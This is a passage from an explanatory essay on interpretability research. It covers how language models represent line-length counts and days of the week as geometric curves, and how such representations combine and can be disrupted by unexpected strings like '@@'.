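Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do something very similar with the actual curves. Before the rotation, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count's vector aligns almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly greater width. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, but several heads with different rotations can together distinguish these cases.

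Near its end, the network represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues used this boundary to predict line breaks in real data, it ranked a randomly chosen break above a randomly chosen non-break 91 per cent of the time.

They also tested the explanation by intervening. They took an activation a at a count of 42, subtracted the average for 42 and added the average for another count c:

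a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly, even when the change was confined to the six dimensions. Removing those dimensions hurt predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. The averages come from real text, and using them leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, which limits the risk of an unnatural state but doesn't remove it.

The ten features describe the same curve, and Gurnee and colleagues think a description in terms of features can be true. But it breaks the computation into many small interactions, a drawback they call a "complexity tax". The curves gave them a simpler account, but they found the curves only with the help of the features. They had first searched for the count directly and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model represents the count and the line width separately. The method also works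 best for a known quantity that researchers can label in the data, and something like irony may be difficult to label.

### Seven days on a circle

Line lengths take 150 closely spaced values, so real texts fill in most of the curve. There are only seven days of the week, and fitting a smooth circle through seven points doesn't show whether the positions between them mean anything. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. Mentioning an early time of day moved the activations slightly towards the previous day, and mentioning a late time moved them towards the next.

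Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in three language models and reported mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the output changed little near each day of the week and quickly in between. When they did the same at a layer close to the output, the change was smoother, which may explain why earlier work that steered at a late layer found smooth changes.

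They then looked for something that the gaps between days might represent. Stating a time of day moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by at most about a minute, while a push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the circle.

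Prompts that gave two possible days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps either. The activations mostly moved towards the centre of the circle, staying in line with one of the two days.

Gupta and colleagues examined about 33,000 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in a day of the week. The activations for each day were widely scattered. When the researchers swapped in the other six days, they found that the preceding text mostly shifted all seven activations together. After they subtracted this common shift, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, and the activations formed seven clusters with gaps between them.

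The evidence from time of day and natural text is fairly strong. The seven-step response is weaker evidence, because the output scores for the names of the days account for much but not all of it. The result may not apply to quantities that are truly continuous. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), for example, studies how a model represents the mean of a normal distribution, which can take any value. Gupta and colleagues leave such quantities to future work. Until someone tests a particular curve in this way, steering between its known points may produce states that don't correspond to anything the model normally represents.

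### From parts to combinations

Bhalla and colleagues use a simple model of how feature manifolds combine, in which an activation is the sum of one point from each manifold in use:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + … + f_s(m_s)

Here m₁ is a position on the first manifold, such as a particular year, and f₁ turns it into an activation vector. They don't claim that real networks work exactly like this. If a network did, and it represented 50 quantities with 100 distinguishable positions each, researchers would need to understand only 5,000 positions to know what any of the 100^50 = 10^100 possible activations represents.

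To predict the output, researchers would also have to know how later layers combine the quantities. Line breaking is a favourable case. With 150 character counts, 28 line widths and next words of up to 15 characters, there are 63,000 combinations. But the model first compares the count with the width, which gives 4,200 combinations, and then compares the number of characters left with the length of the next word. If we consider only the last 40 characters of a line, this second stage adds 600 combinations, for a total of 4,800. The total stays small because each stage combines only two quantities. A computation that combined twenty quantities without breaking into stages would bring back the exponential growth.

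Even in line breaking, a part of the network can interact with unexpected input. When Gurnee and colleagues looked at other kinds of text, they found that some of the heads involved in counting characters also respond to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the passage about aluminium, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a line break. Of the 180 two-character strings they then tried, most had a moderate effect, and a few, mainly strings common in code, had a large one.

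The original explanation was correct for ordinary prose, which the researchers had used to develop it. Other data revealed a further role, as with the neurons in BERT. Gurnee and colleagues found this weakness because they already knew which heads to examine. A blind search through possible texts would have been very unlikely to find and explain it.

For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Studies of single quantities are still far from making such predictions possible. Gurnee and colleagues don't explain how the model estimates the line width from several earlier lines, how it handles uncertainty about the count, or what it does when the next word consists of several tokens. A full account of a language model would have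 to cover many thousands of such computations and how they affect one another. Turner and colleagues found tens of millions of useful connections in a one-layer model, which suggests that the interactions could be much harder to describe than the parts.
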